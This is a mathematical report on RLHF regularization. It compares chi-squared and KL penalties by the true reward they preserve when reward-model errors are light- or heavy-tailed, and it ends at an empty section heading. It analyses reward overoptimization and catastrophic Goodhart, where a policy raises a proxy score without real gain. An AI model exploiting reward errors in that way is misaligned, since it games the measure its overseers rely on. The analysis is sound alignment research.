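# What chi-squared regularization costs in true reward when reward errors are light-tailed

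## Imperfect rewards and two ways to limit optimization

Chi-squared regularization limits how far training on an imperfect reward can move a language model from its starting behaviour. KL regularization, the usual technique, measures that distance differently. Both are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a model learns to produce answers people prefer.

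RLHF starts from a language model that already writes fluent answers. People pick the better answer from pairs it writes, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Further training then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher scores.

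A score learned this way always contains some error, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, attribute to insufficient data and human biases, among other factors. Raters compared answers from the original model, so the score is most reliable on similar answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe how a model in training can drift away from the answers the comparisons covered, to ones the reward model scores inaccurately. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequence in a synthetic setup, with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the human raters. The gold reward rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and then declined, according to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*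 (2026). Training therefore penalizes drift by maximizing the score minus a multiple of the model's distance from the original.

### Proxy, error and density ratio

Write $U$ for the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes. Write $V$ for the true value, which is what the designer wants and which the score partly leaves out or distorts. The error $X$ is whatever separates them:

$$U = V + X.$$

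This definition does not require $X$ to have mean zero or to be independent of $V$. Some theorems on the subject need these extra assumptions.

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before optimization ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs). For a new policy $\pi$, the density ratio $w(y)=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ says how many times likelier output $y$ has become. Its average under the reference policy is always 1. The true gain, meaning the expected true value under the new policy minus that under the reference policy, is therefore a covariance:

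$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[V]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(w,V).$$

The gain in proxy reward is $\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(w,V)+\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(w,X)$, and only the first term is a gain in true reward. So comparing the regularizers means comparing how $w$ depends on $U$.

Two distances matter here. The KL divergence is the average of $\log w$ under the new policy, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The chi-squared divergence is the average of $w^2$ under the reference policy, minus 1:

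$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log w],\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]-1=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]-1.$$

In the last form, an output that becomes a thousand times more likely adds about 6.9 to the KL divergence and 1,000 to the chi-squared divergence per unit of its new probability. The KL divergence never exceeds $\chi^2$, but $\chi^2$ can be very large while the KL divergence is small.

### Two penalties, two reweighting rules

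Both training objectives have the same form. Choose weights $w\ge 0$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]=1$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[wU]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[f(w)],$$

where $f(w)=w\log w$ gives the KL penalty and $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ gives half the chi-squared divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, any output with positive weight satisfies $U-\beta f'(w)=\lambda$.

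For KL, $f'(w)=\log w+1$. Solving for $w$ gives exponential tilting:

$$w=\frac{e^{U/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{U/\beta}\big].$$

For chi-squared, $f'(w)=w-1$, so $w$ is a straight line in $U$. The line would go negative for low scores, and no probability can, so the weight stops at zero. The result is linear reweighting with a cut-off:

$$w=\frac{\max(U-\tau,\,0)}{\beta},$$

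where the threshold $\tau$ makes the weights average 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give this as the exact optimum. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, state a general formula, $w=(f')^{-1}((U-\lambda)/\beta)$, for a whole family of divergences, but pure chi-squared falls outside its conditions. The reason is the cut-off. The derivative of $w\log w$ runs to minus infinity as $w$ approaches zero, which keeps every output alive under a KL penalty. The chi-squared derivative stays finite there, so an output can vanish altogether.

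The rules differ far more at the other end of the scale. If scores span a range $R$, tilting gives the top output $e^{R/\beta}$ times the weight of the bottom output. Under linear reweighting, no weight can exceed $1+R/\beta$, because $\tau$ is never more than $\beta$ below the average score. For $R=10$ and $\beta=1$, the ratio under tilting is about 22,000, while the maximum weight under linear reweighting is 11.

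### A worked example

Take a model with four possible answers to one question. The reward model is half a point too harsh on the worst answer and half a point too generous to the best. The average proxy reward under the reference policy is 1, and the average true value is 1.15. With $\beta=1$:

| Answer | Reference probability | $V$ | $X$ | $U$ | $w$, tilting | New probability, tilting | $w$, linear | New probability, linear |
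|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.173 | 1 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 | 1.57 | 0.314 | 2 | 0.400 |
| D | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.27 | 0.427 | 3 | 0.300 |

For tilting, the normalizer is $Z=0.4+0.3e+0.2e^2+0.1e^3\approx 4.70$, and each weight is $e^{U}/4.70$.

Applying the linear rule requires finding $\tau$, and Huang and Block's paper gives a simple procedure for discrete scores. The procedure starts with every answer included, which makes $\tau$ the average score minus $\beta$. If $\tau$ is above the lowest score, the procedure drops the lowest answer and solves again. Here $\tau$ starts at $1-1=0$, which equals A's score, so A gets weight zero and each remaining answer's weight equals its score.

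With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.5$, the starting value of $\tau$ is 0.5, which would give A a negative weight, so the cut-off sets A's probability to zero. Recomputing without A gives $\tau=(1-0.5)/0.6\approx0.83$, and the new probabilities of B, C and D are 0.10, 0.47 and 0.43. Tilting at the same $\beta$ gives D a probability of 0.75. Because D has the highest true reward, tilting does better here, with a true gain of 1.17 against 0.97 for the linear rule.

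### Light and heavy tails

Whether concentration on top scores is wise depends on how the reward model comes to give them. The relevant property is the tail of the error, the rate at which $P(X>x)$ falls as $x$ grows. An error is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than every exponential, which Kwa and colleagues write as

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

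It is light-tailed, in the sense used here, if the chance falls at least exponentially fast.

A standard Gaussian error is light-tailed: its tail shrinks roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$, which overwhelms $e^{tx}$ for any $t$. The chance of an error above 10 is about $10^{-23}$. A Pareto error has $P(X>x)=x^{-a}$ for $x\ge1$, and $e^{tx}x^{-a}$ goes to infinity however small $t$ is. With $a=3$, the chance of an error above 10 is one in a thousand. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite set of outputs has a largest error and so cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call an error "effectively" heavy-tailed when it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. (The literature on chi-squared penalties also calls the resulting policy "heavy-tailed", meaning that it spreads probability widely over answers. That has nothing to do with the tail of the error.)

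Exponential weighting is sensitive to the tail because extreme scores dominate unless their probability falls faster than the exponential weight grows. Suppose we add a fifth answer to the earlier four, with reference probability one in a million and a score of 30. At $\beta=1$ its unnormalized weight is $e^{30}\approx10^{13}$, which far outweighs the factor of a million, so tilting gives it practically all the probability. The linear rule multiplies its probability by 30, to about 3 in 100,000. For a continuous score, the same comparison between probability and weight determines whether $Z$ is finite. With Gaussian scores $Z$ is finite for every $\beta$, but with Pareto scores it is infinite for every $\beta$, and the KL-penalized objective has no optimum.

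Kwa and colleagues prove the underlying fact: if the reference distribution of a reward is heavy-tailed, some policy reaches an average reward as high as one likes at a KL divergence as small as one likes. Their construction picks a high score $t$ and raises the chance of exceeding it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. The average rises by at least about $c$, while the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

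For a Pareto score, the logarithm grows only like $\log t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases. For a Gaussian score, the logarithm grows like $t^2/2$, so the KL divergence increases. In the Pareto case with $a=3$, $c=10$ and $t=1000$, the policy raises the average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. If the extreme scores are error, this is the start of what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, where the proxy reward rises without limit and the true gain stays near zero.

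The chi-squared penalty has its own breaking point. It needs a finite variance, so at $a\le2$ its objective is unbounded too.

### Equal in which unit?

Judging which rule loses more true reward requires holding something fixed. The three natural choices are the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence and the coefficient $\beta$. Both divergences can be measured for any policy, whichever penalty produced it. For example, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the chi-squared divergence to describe how well the reference policy covers an exponentially tilted one.

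In the four-answer example the choice of unit changes the winner:

| Held equal | Proxy gain, tilting | Proxy gain, linear | True gain, tilting | True gain, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| KL divergence of 0.54 nats | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Part of this pattern follows from how the two rules are defined. Tilting maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence, so no other policy with the same KL divergence can have a higher proxy reward. The same is true of the linear rule at equal chi-squared divergence. Each rule's advantage in proxy reward under its own divergence is therefore not evidence about which one to use. The definitions don't guarantee the same advantage in true reward, but the gain in true reward follows the proxy here because the errors are small and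 the proxy ranks the answers correctly.

Practitioners tend to use KL to measure optimization. Kwa and colleagues note that trainers often adjust $\beta$ during a run to keep the KL divergence near a target. But according to a LessWrong post about the gold-reward experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, KL distance is not a reliable measure of optimization power when comparing different methods. A reply under the post explains that KL was used anyway mostly because earlier work had used it.

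Comparing the rules at equal $\beta$ seems most practical, since $\beta$ is the number an engineer sets. It is also the easiest comparison to get wrong, because papers scale the penalty differently. Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half in their definition of the chi-squared divergence in both papers, but the training objective in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* drops it. Wu and colleagues leave it out of their definition. Omitting the factor doubles the penalty at the same $\beta$. When the factor is included and $\beta$ is large, the two rules agree to first order, both giving $w\approx1+(U-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[U])/\beta$. This report keeps the factor so that differences at equal $\beta$ come from the shapes of the rules.

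In the example, the linear rule achieves about 8% less true gain than tilting at equal $\beta$ and 11% less at equal KL divergence, but 7% more at equal chi-squared divergence. The linear rule is also barely affected by the fifth answer, the one-in-a-million output with a score of 30, which helps only if that score is a mistake. Four invented answers are not enough to show how these percentages grow as optimization gets stronger, but the growth can be calculated for Gaussian error, where both rules have exact solutions.

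## Exact calculation with Gaussian error

Suppose that under the reference policy the true value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$. The proxy reward $U$ is then Gaussian with variance $\sigma_U^2=\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2$. Setting the means to zero loses no generality, because adding a constant to every score changes neither optimum. The normalizer absorbs the constant under tilting, and the threshold $\tau$ rises by the same amount under the linear rule. Wu and colleagues prove the same invariance for their family of divergences.

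### The share of the proxy gain that is real

A high score can come from high true value, from a generous error, or from some of each. For independent Gaussian variables the split follows the variances:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\rho u,\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_U^2}.$$

This is because the difference $V-\rho U$ has covariance $\sigma_V^2-\rho\sigma_U^2=0$ with $U$, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The mean of $V-\rho U$ therefore stays at zero when we condition on $U$.

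Tilting and linear reweighting both compute the weight $w$ from $U$ alone, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[wV]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[w\,\mathbb{E}[V\mid U]\big]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[wU].$$

The true gain is $\rho$ times the proxy gain. If error makes up a fifth of the variance of the score ($\rho=0.8$), the true gain is 80% of the proxy gain, whichever rule set the weights. The rule with the larger proxy gain therefore also has the larger true gain, by the same percentage. This proportionality makes the Gaussian case easy to solve, but it is also the most fragile part of the calculation.

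Gao and colleagues give this formula, with general means, as an identity for "regressional Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the regressional form is the mildest, in which selecting for a high score also selects for noise. They prove the identity for a Gaussian $V$ with an independent error. It is exact if the error is Gaussian. If the error instead lies within a small distance $\delta$ of its mean, the formula has a remainder that becomes negligible relative to the variance of $X$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

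That second result holds at a fixed score, but optimization leads to ever higher scores, and at very high ones the result is too pessimistic. The predicted inflation, $(1-\rho)u$, grows without limit, but an error with mean zero that never exceeds $\delta$ can't inflate any score by more than $\delta$.

Gao and colleagues also point out that under this model the true reward can only rise with the proxy. In their experiments the gold reward eventually fell, so either the noise broke the model's assumptions or something else caused the fall. They mainly blame answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The Gaussian calculation shows how efficiently each rule turns divergence into true reward as long as the errors behave like independent noise, but it can't produce a peak followed by a decline.

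### The gain under exponential tilting

We measure scores in standard deviations, $s=U/\sigma_U$, so $s$ is a standard normal variable with density $\varphi(s)=e^{-s^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. All gains below are in units of $\sigma_U$. Multiplying them by $\rho\sigma_U$, which equals $\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma_V$, converts them to gains in true reward.

With $a=\sigma_U/\beta$, the tilting weight is $w=e^{as-a^2/2}$. Multiplying it by the reference density and completing the square gives

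$$\varphi(s)\,e^{as-a^2/2}=\varphi(s-a).$$

The distribution of scores slides up by $a$ and keeps its shape, so the gain is $a$. The average of $\log w=as-a^2/2$ under the new policy is $a^2-a^2/2=a^2/2$. Hence

$$\text{gain}=\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}},\qquad 1+\chi^2=e^{a^2}.$$

One nat buys 1.41 standard deviations and four nats buy 2.83.

In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that if the reward $U$ is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, meaning that $\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(U-\mathbb{E}U)}\le\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ for all $\lambda$, then no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. He notes that only a reward with fatter tails, not a better training algorithm, can beat this square-root law.

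*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves a similar ceiling for the true reward itself when true rewards are Gaussian. The argument takes a few lines. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$, $\mathbb{E}_P f\le D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)+\log\mathbb{E}_Q e^{f}$. Take $P$ as the new policy, $Q$ as the reference policy and $f=\theta V$ for a positive number $\theta$, and divide by $\theta$:

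$$\text{true gain}\le\frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{\theta}+\frac{\theta\sigma_V^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $\theta=\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}/\sigma_V$, where it equals $\sigma_V\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. Only a perfect reward model can reach this bound. Tilting on a noisy score achieves a fraction $\sqrt{\rho}$ of it, so if error makes up one fifth of the score's variance, the true gain is 11% below the bound at any KL divergence.

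The same paper adds a second ceiling that depends on data. With $M$ human comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all possible responses relevant to a given prompt, the true gain can't exceed $\sigma_V\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ however large the KL divergence. The independent-error model has no such limit because its $\rho$ is the same at every score. Under this ceiling, the model's square-root curve can't continue once the KL divergence is well past $\log(pM)$.

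Measured scores follow the square-root law only approximately. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly linearly with $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, the curve bent down slightly and a straight line fitted poorly.

### The gain under linear reweighting

Write $t=\tau/\sigma_U$ for the standardized threshold and $Q(t)$ for the upper tail of the normal distribution, the chance that $s$ exceeds $t$. The weights must average 1, which fixes the denominator:

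$$w=\frac{\max(s-t,0)}{m(t)},\qquad m(t)=\int_t^\infty (s-t)\,\varphi(s)\,ds=\varphi(t)-tQ(t).$$

Comparing this with the original form of the rule gives $\beta=\sigma_U\,m(t)$. A lower coefficient means a higher threshold.

The gain is the reference average of $s\,w$. Because $\varphi'(s)=-s\varphi(s)$, integration by parts gives

$$\int_t^\infty s\,(s-t)\,\varphi(s)\,ds=\int_t^\infty\varphi(s)\,ds=Q(t),$$

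so the gain is $Q(t)/m(t)$. The two divergences are

$$1+\chi^2=\frac{(1+t^2)Q(t)-t\varphi(t)}{m(t)^2},\qquad D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(s-t)]-\log m(t).$$

The average of the logarithm needs numerical integration in general, but at $t=0$ everything has a closed form.

At $t=0$ the rule drops every answer with a below-average score and weights the rest in proportion to how far their scores are above average. Since $Q(0)=\tfrac12$ and $m(0)=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.399$, the gain is $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$. The chi-squared divergence satisfies $1+\chi^2=\tfrac12\cdot2\pi=\pi$, so $\chi^2=\pi-1\approx2.14$.

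Scores under the new policy follow a Rayleigh distribution, with density $s\,e^{-s^2/2}$ for positive $s$. The average of $\log s$ under this distribution is $(\log2-\gamma)/2\approx0.058$, where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. Adding $-\log m(0)\approx0.919$ gives a KL divergence of 0.977 nats.

Tilting with a KL divergence of 0.977 nats gains $\sqrt{2\times0.977}=1.398$. Tilting with a chi-squared divergence of $\pi-1$ gains $\sqrt{\log\pi}=1.070$. The linear rule gains 1.253, which is 10% less than the first and 17% more than the second.

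Other thresholds give the same ranking:

| Threshold $t$ | Linear gain | KL (nats) | Tilting gain, equal KL | Linear as share of tilting | $\chi^2$ | Tilting gain, equal $\chi^2$ | Tilting as share of linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.777 | 0.37 | 0.864 | 90% | 0.64 | 0.703 | 91% |
| 0 | 1.253 | 0.98 | 1.398 | 90% | 2.14 | 1.070 | 85% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 2.18 | 2.089 | 91% | 9.85 | 1.544 | 81% |
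| 2 | 2.679 | 4.16 | 2.883 | 93% | 79.0 | 2.093 | 78% |

The shares apply to true gain as well as proxy gain, since $\rho$ cancels. At equal KL divergence, chi-squared regularization therefore loses about a tenth of the true gain when errors are Gaussian. A more accurate reward model can make up for this loss. At about one nat and the same $\sigma_V$, linear reweighting with $\rho=0.75$ achieves the same true gain as tilting with $\rho=0.60$.

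Best-of-$n$ sampling, which practitioners use routinely, is a useful comparison because it also selects outputs by $U$ alone, although it uses only the ranking of the scores and not their size. For continuous scores, its KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. Mroueh lists an upper bound of $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$ on its chi-squared divergence, which continuous scores attain. On Gaussian scores, best-of-4 gains 1.03 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, which is 91% of what tilting gains at the same KL divergence. Linear reweighting gains 89%, so it uses KL divergence about as efficiently as best-of-4.

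A real training run may not show the missing tenth. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence, as expected from the theory, but they measured no improvement in the gold reward at that KL divergence. Under independent Gaussian error, a fraction $\rho$ of the extra proxy reward would have been real. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their reinforcement learning also used much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so it was far from the exact optimum assumed in the table.

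### Very weak and very strong optimization

The relative loss at equal KL divergence peaks at 10.6%, near 0.65 nats, and goes to zero in both directions.

Under a strong penalty, almost every output keeps a positive weight and $w\approx1+\varepsilon s$, with $\varepsilon=\sigma_U/\beta$ small. The gain is $\varepsilon$. Expanding $w\log w$ and averaging over the normal distribution gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^4}{4}.$$

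At that KL divergence, tilting would gain about $\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon^2/4)$, so the linear rule loses a fraction of about $\varepsilon^2/4$ of the gain, or half the KL divergence in nats. At 0.01 nats, the loss is half a percent.

Under a weak penalty the threshold $t$ is high. Just above it the normal density falls almost exactly like $e^{-t(s-t)}$, and the selected scores lie on average $2/t$ above the threshold. To leading order the linear rule gains $t+2/t$ and spends $t^2/2+\log t+1.34$ nats. Tilting with the same number of nats gains about $t+(\log t+1.34)/t$. The relative loss is then roughly

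$$\frac{\log t-0.66}{t^2},$$

which goes to zero, though slowly. At $t=5$, or 15.5 nats, the exact loss is still 3.6%. Measured in standard deviations of $U$, the gap is about 0.2 at both 4 and 15 nats, so the percentage falls mainly because the total gain keeps growing.

This is because the KL divergence in a Gaussian tail depends mostly on how high the selected scores are. Both rules end up concentrating on scores near $\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$, and the exact shape of the weights around that point matters little.

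At equal chi-squared divergence, the loss from choosing tilting is near zero under a strong penalty and grows as the penalty weakens. For a high threshold $t$, the linear rule has $1+\chi^2\approx2t/\varphi(t)$, whose logarithm is about $t^2/2$. Tilting with the same chi-squared divergence gains only about $t/\sqrt2$, so its share of the linear rule's gain falls towards 71%. Tilting shifts the average but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it includes some answers well above the new average. Their very large density ratios weigh far more in the chi-squared divergence than in the KL divergence.

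A designer who measures policy change by KL divergence loses at most about a tenth by choosing the linear rule, while one who measures it by chi-squared divergence can lose almost three times that share by choosing tilting. These percentages don't show which divergence tracks the harm from reward errors. With Gaussian errors, neither divergence does, because the true gain depends only on the proxy gain.

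### Equal coefficients

The gap looks much larger at equal $\beta$. Tilting gains $\sigma_U/\beta$, which is $1/m(t)$ when $\beta=\sigma_U m(t)$, while the linear rule gains $Q(t)/m(t)$. The linear rule therefore achieves exactly a fraction $Q(t)$ of the tilting gain, where $Q(t)$ is the fraction of reference outputs that keep a positive weight.

| $\beta/\sigma_U$ | Linear gain | Linear KL (nats) | Tilting gain | Tilting KL (nats) | Linear as share of tilting |
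|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.083 | 0.777 | 0.37 | 0.923 | 0.43 | 84% |
| 0.399 | 1.253 | 0.98 | 2.507 | 3.14 | 50% |
| 0.083 | 1.904 | 2.18 | 12.0 | 72 | 16% |
| 0.0085 | 2.679 | 4.16 | 118 | 6,936 | 2.3% |

Nearly all of this gap comes from extra optimization pressure. In the second row, tilting gains 1.253 standard deviations more than the linear rule, but its KL divergence is more than three times as large. Raising the tilting coefficient to $0.715\,\sigma_U$ gives both rules a KL divergence of 0.977 nats and reduces the tilting gain to 1.398. The remaining advantage of 0.144 is due to efficiency. The other 1.109 came from optimizing harder, and the linear rule could gain that too with a lower coefficient.

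The last two rows also rely on the Gaussian assumption far outside the range where anyone could check it. Under the reference policy, a score at least 12 standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about $10^{-33}$. A language model may have no output that scores so high, and if it does, nobody will have sampled one from the reference policy to check whether the score is reliable. Swapping one penalty for the other at the same coefficient in a training run mostly measures this difference in pressure.

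### When linear reweighting is the better rule per nat

Tilting wins at equal KL divergence because the expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. For a general relation, write $h(u)=\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]$. Among rules that see only the score, the best one for true value at a given KL divergence maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,h(U)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\log w]$$

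for some multiplier $\lambda$. This is the usual KL problem with $h(U)$ in place of $U$, so the answer is

$$w\propto e^{h(U)/\lambda}.$$

This is ordinary tilting with $\beta=\lambda/\rho$ when $h(u)=\rho u$, but tilting on the raw score gives the wrong weights if $h$ is curved.

Linear reweighting matches the best weights when $e^{h(u)/\lambda}$ is proportional to $u-\tau$, that is, when

$$h(u)=\lambda\log(u-\tau)+\text{constant}\qquad\text{for }u>\tau.$$

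Expected true value must rise steeply just above the threshold and then more and more slowly as the score increases. For an exact match, it would have to be minus infinity below the threshold, because a KL penalty never removes an output with finite value. The match also holds at only one penalty strength, $\lambda$. With the same $h$ but a different multiplier $\lambda'$, the best weight is $(u-\tau)^{\lambda/\lambda'}$.

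The linear rule is equivalent to exponential tilting applied to a compressed score. A KL penalty with the reward $\beta\log(U-\tau)$ yields the same policy as a chi-squared penalty with the reward $U$. *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* (2026) proves a general version of this equivalence for learning problems that minimize average loss. For two penalties built from strictly convex, differentiable functions, some transformation of the loss gives both penalties the same solution. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives such a transformation of the reward between the two directions of KL divergence. Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to guessing how quickly additional score loses its value.

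A bounded true value is enough to reverse the ranking. Let $V$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the chance that an answer with standardized score $s$ is correct be $\Phi(s)=1-Q(s)$. Half of the reference answers are then correct. Tilting by $a$ raises the share of correct answers to $\Phi(a/\sqrt2)$. The linear rule at $t=0$ raises it to

$$\int_0^\infty s\,e^{-s^2/2}\,\Phi(s)\,ds=\frac12+\frac{1}{2\sqrt2}\approx0.854.$$

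At the same 0.977 nats tilting reaches 0.839. The linear rule's true gain is 4% larger, even though its proxy gain is still 10% smaller. The order depends on the strength of optimization:

| KL (nats) | Correct answers, tilting | Correct answers, linear | True gain of linear relative to tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 72.9% | 72.5% | −2% |
| 0.98 | 83.9% | 85.4% | +4% |
| 2.18 | 93.0% | 95.7% | +6% |

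With little optimization, most scores lie where $\Phi$ is nearly straight, and tilting keeps its advantage over the linear rule. With more optimization, tilting uses KL divergence to shift probability from answers with a score of 2, 98% of which are already correct, to answers with a score of 3. The linear rule then does better because the probability of a correct answer cannot exceed 1, while the proxy reward is unbounded. This happens even though the errors in this example include no extreme values.

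This matters for tasks graded as right or wrong. The loss of a tenth applies when true value grows in proportion to the score. Where quality saturates, the loss can vanish or become a gain. The loss would be larger if $h$ curved upwards, making the highest scores worth more than proportionally, because the best weights would then rise even faster than the weights from tilting.

### What happens as the penalty vanishes

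Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues extends part of the Gaussian result to other light-tailed distributions. Suppose that $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, that $V$ has no upper bound and that $U$ has a continuous distribution. Write $\pi^*(\beta)$ for the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. Then

$$\lim_{\beta\to0^+}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*(\beta)}[V]=\infty.$$

With enough optimization, true value rises past any level despite the error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

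Their proof splits the outcomes at the median score, and in its last line it takes half the average of $V$ to be infinite in the limit, which is what it set out to show. Independence offers a more direct route. The tilting weight factors into two pieces,

$$\frac{e^{U/\beta}}{Z}=\frac{e^{V/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{V/\beta}]}\cdot\frac{e^{X/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{X/\beta}]},$$

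so the new policy tilts $V$ exactly as it would if the score contained no error. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the average of a tilted variable approaches its upper limit, and $V$ has none. In the Gaussian case the true gain is $\sigma_V^2/\beta$, with no trace of $\sigma_X$. The error's only effect is on the divergence. The KL divergence is the sum of a part spent on $V$ and a part spent on $X$, and for Gaussian variables the useful part is the fraction $\rho$.

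The factorization requires both averages in the denominators to be finite for every $\beta$. Gaussian tails satisfy this, but "light-tailed" also covers exponential tails, which don't. Suppose $P(X>x)=e^{-x}$ for positive $x$ and $V$ is Gaussian. Then the normalizer is infinite for every $\beta\le1$, and no optimal policy exists. For $\beta>1$, the true gain is $\sigma_V^2/\beta$, so it stays below $\sigma_V^2$ even as the proxy reward goes to infinity. The theorem therefore needs tails that fall faster than every exponential.

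The theorem also gives no rate, in $\beta$ or in KL divergence, at which true reward grows, so it can't be used to predict how much true reward a realistic amount of training would produce. Take a standard Gaussian error and a true value $V$ whose density falls like $e^{-v^4/4}$, which is unbounded but has a much thinner tail than a Gaussian. For small $\beta$, tilting raises the average of $V$ to about $\beta^{-1/3}$, while the error accounts for about $1/(2\beta^2)$ nats, nearly the whole divergence. The average true value therefore grows roughly like $(2D_{\text{KL}})^{1/6}$. Increasing the KL divergence tenfold multiplies it by about 1.5, compared with about 3.2 if $V$ is Gaussian, although the theorem gives the same infinite limit in both cases.

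Theorem 4 concerns the KL penalty only, but the linear rule has a similar guarantee through another result in the same paper. Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues considers selection by a hard cut-off, which keeps every output with a score above some level $r$ at its relative reference probability. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, $V$ has a finite mean and no upper bound, and $P(X>x+1)/P(X>x)$ goes to zero, then $\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>r]$ goes to infinity with $r$. Linear weights are an average of such cut-offs, because

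$$\max(U-\tau,0)=\int_\tau^\infty \mathbf{1}\{U>r\}\,dr,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{U>r\}$ equals 1 if the score exceeds $r$ and 0 otherwise. The true value under linear reweighting is therefore a weighted average of $\mathbb{E}[V\mid U>r]$ over levels $r$ above $\tau$. As $\beta$ goes to zero $\tau$ goes to infinity, every term in that average grows without limit, and the average does too. Under these conditions the chi-squared penalty slows the growth of true value at a given $\beta$ without putting a ceiling on it.

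## Rare extreme scores that may be real value or error

With Gaussian error, expected true value rises in proportion to the score. This fails when the true value or the error is heavy-tailed. A very high score then almost always comes from an extreme value of just one of the two, and the true gain depends on which one.

Suppose the proxy reward $U$ is the sum of two independent terms, one standard Gaussian and the other Pareto with exponent 3. The Pareto term exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$. In one case the Pareto term is the true value $V$ and the Gaussian term is the error $X$, and in the other the labels are swapped. $U$ has the same distribution in both cases, so any rule that uses only $U$ chooses the same policy, with the same proxy gain and the same divergences.

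Tweedie's formula, a standard result for Gaussian terms, shows how much of a score the Gaussian term accounts for. If $f_U$ is the density of $U$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Gaussian term}\mid U=u]=-\frac{d}{du}\log f_U(u)\approx\frac4u\quad\text{for large }u,$$

because the density falls like $u^{-4}$. At a score of 1,000 the Gaussian term averages 0.004. The expected true value of such an output is therefore about 1,000 if the Pareto term is value, and 0.004 if it is error. No sample of scores, however large, can tell the two cases apart. Someone has to examine the high-scoring outputs.

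### Raising the average score at almost no KL cost

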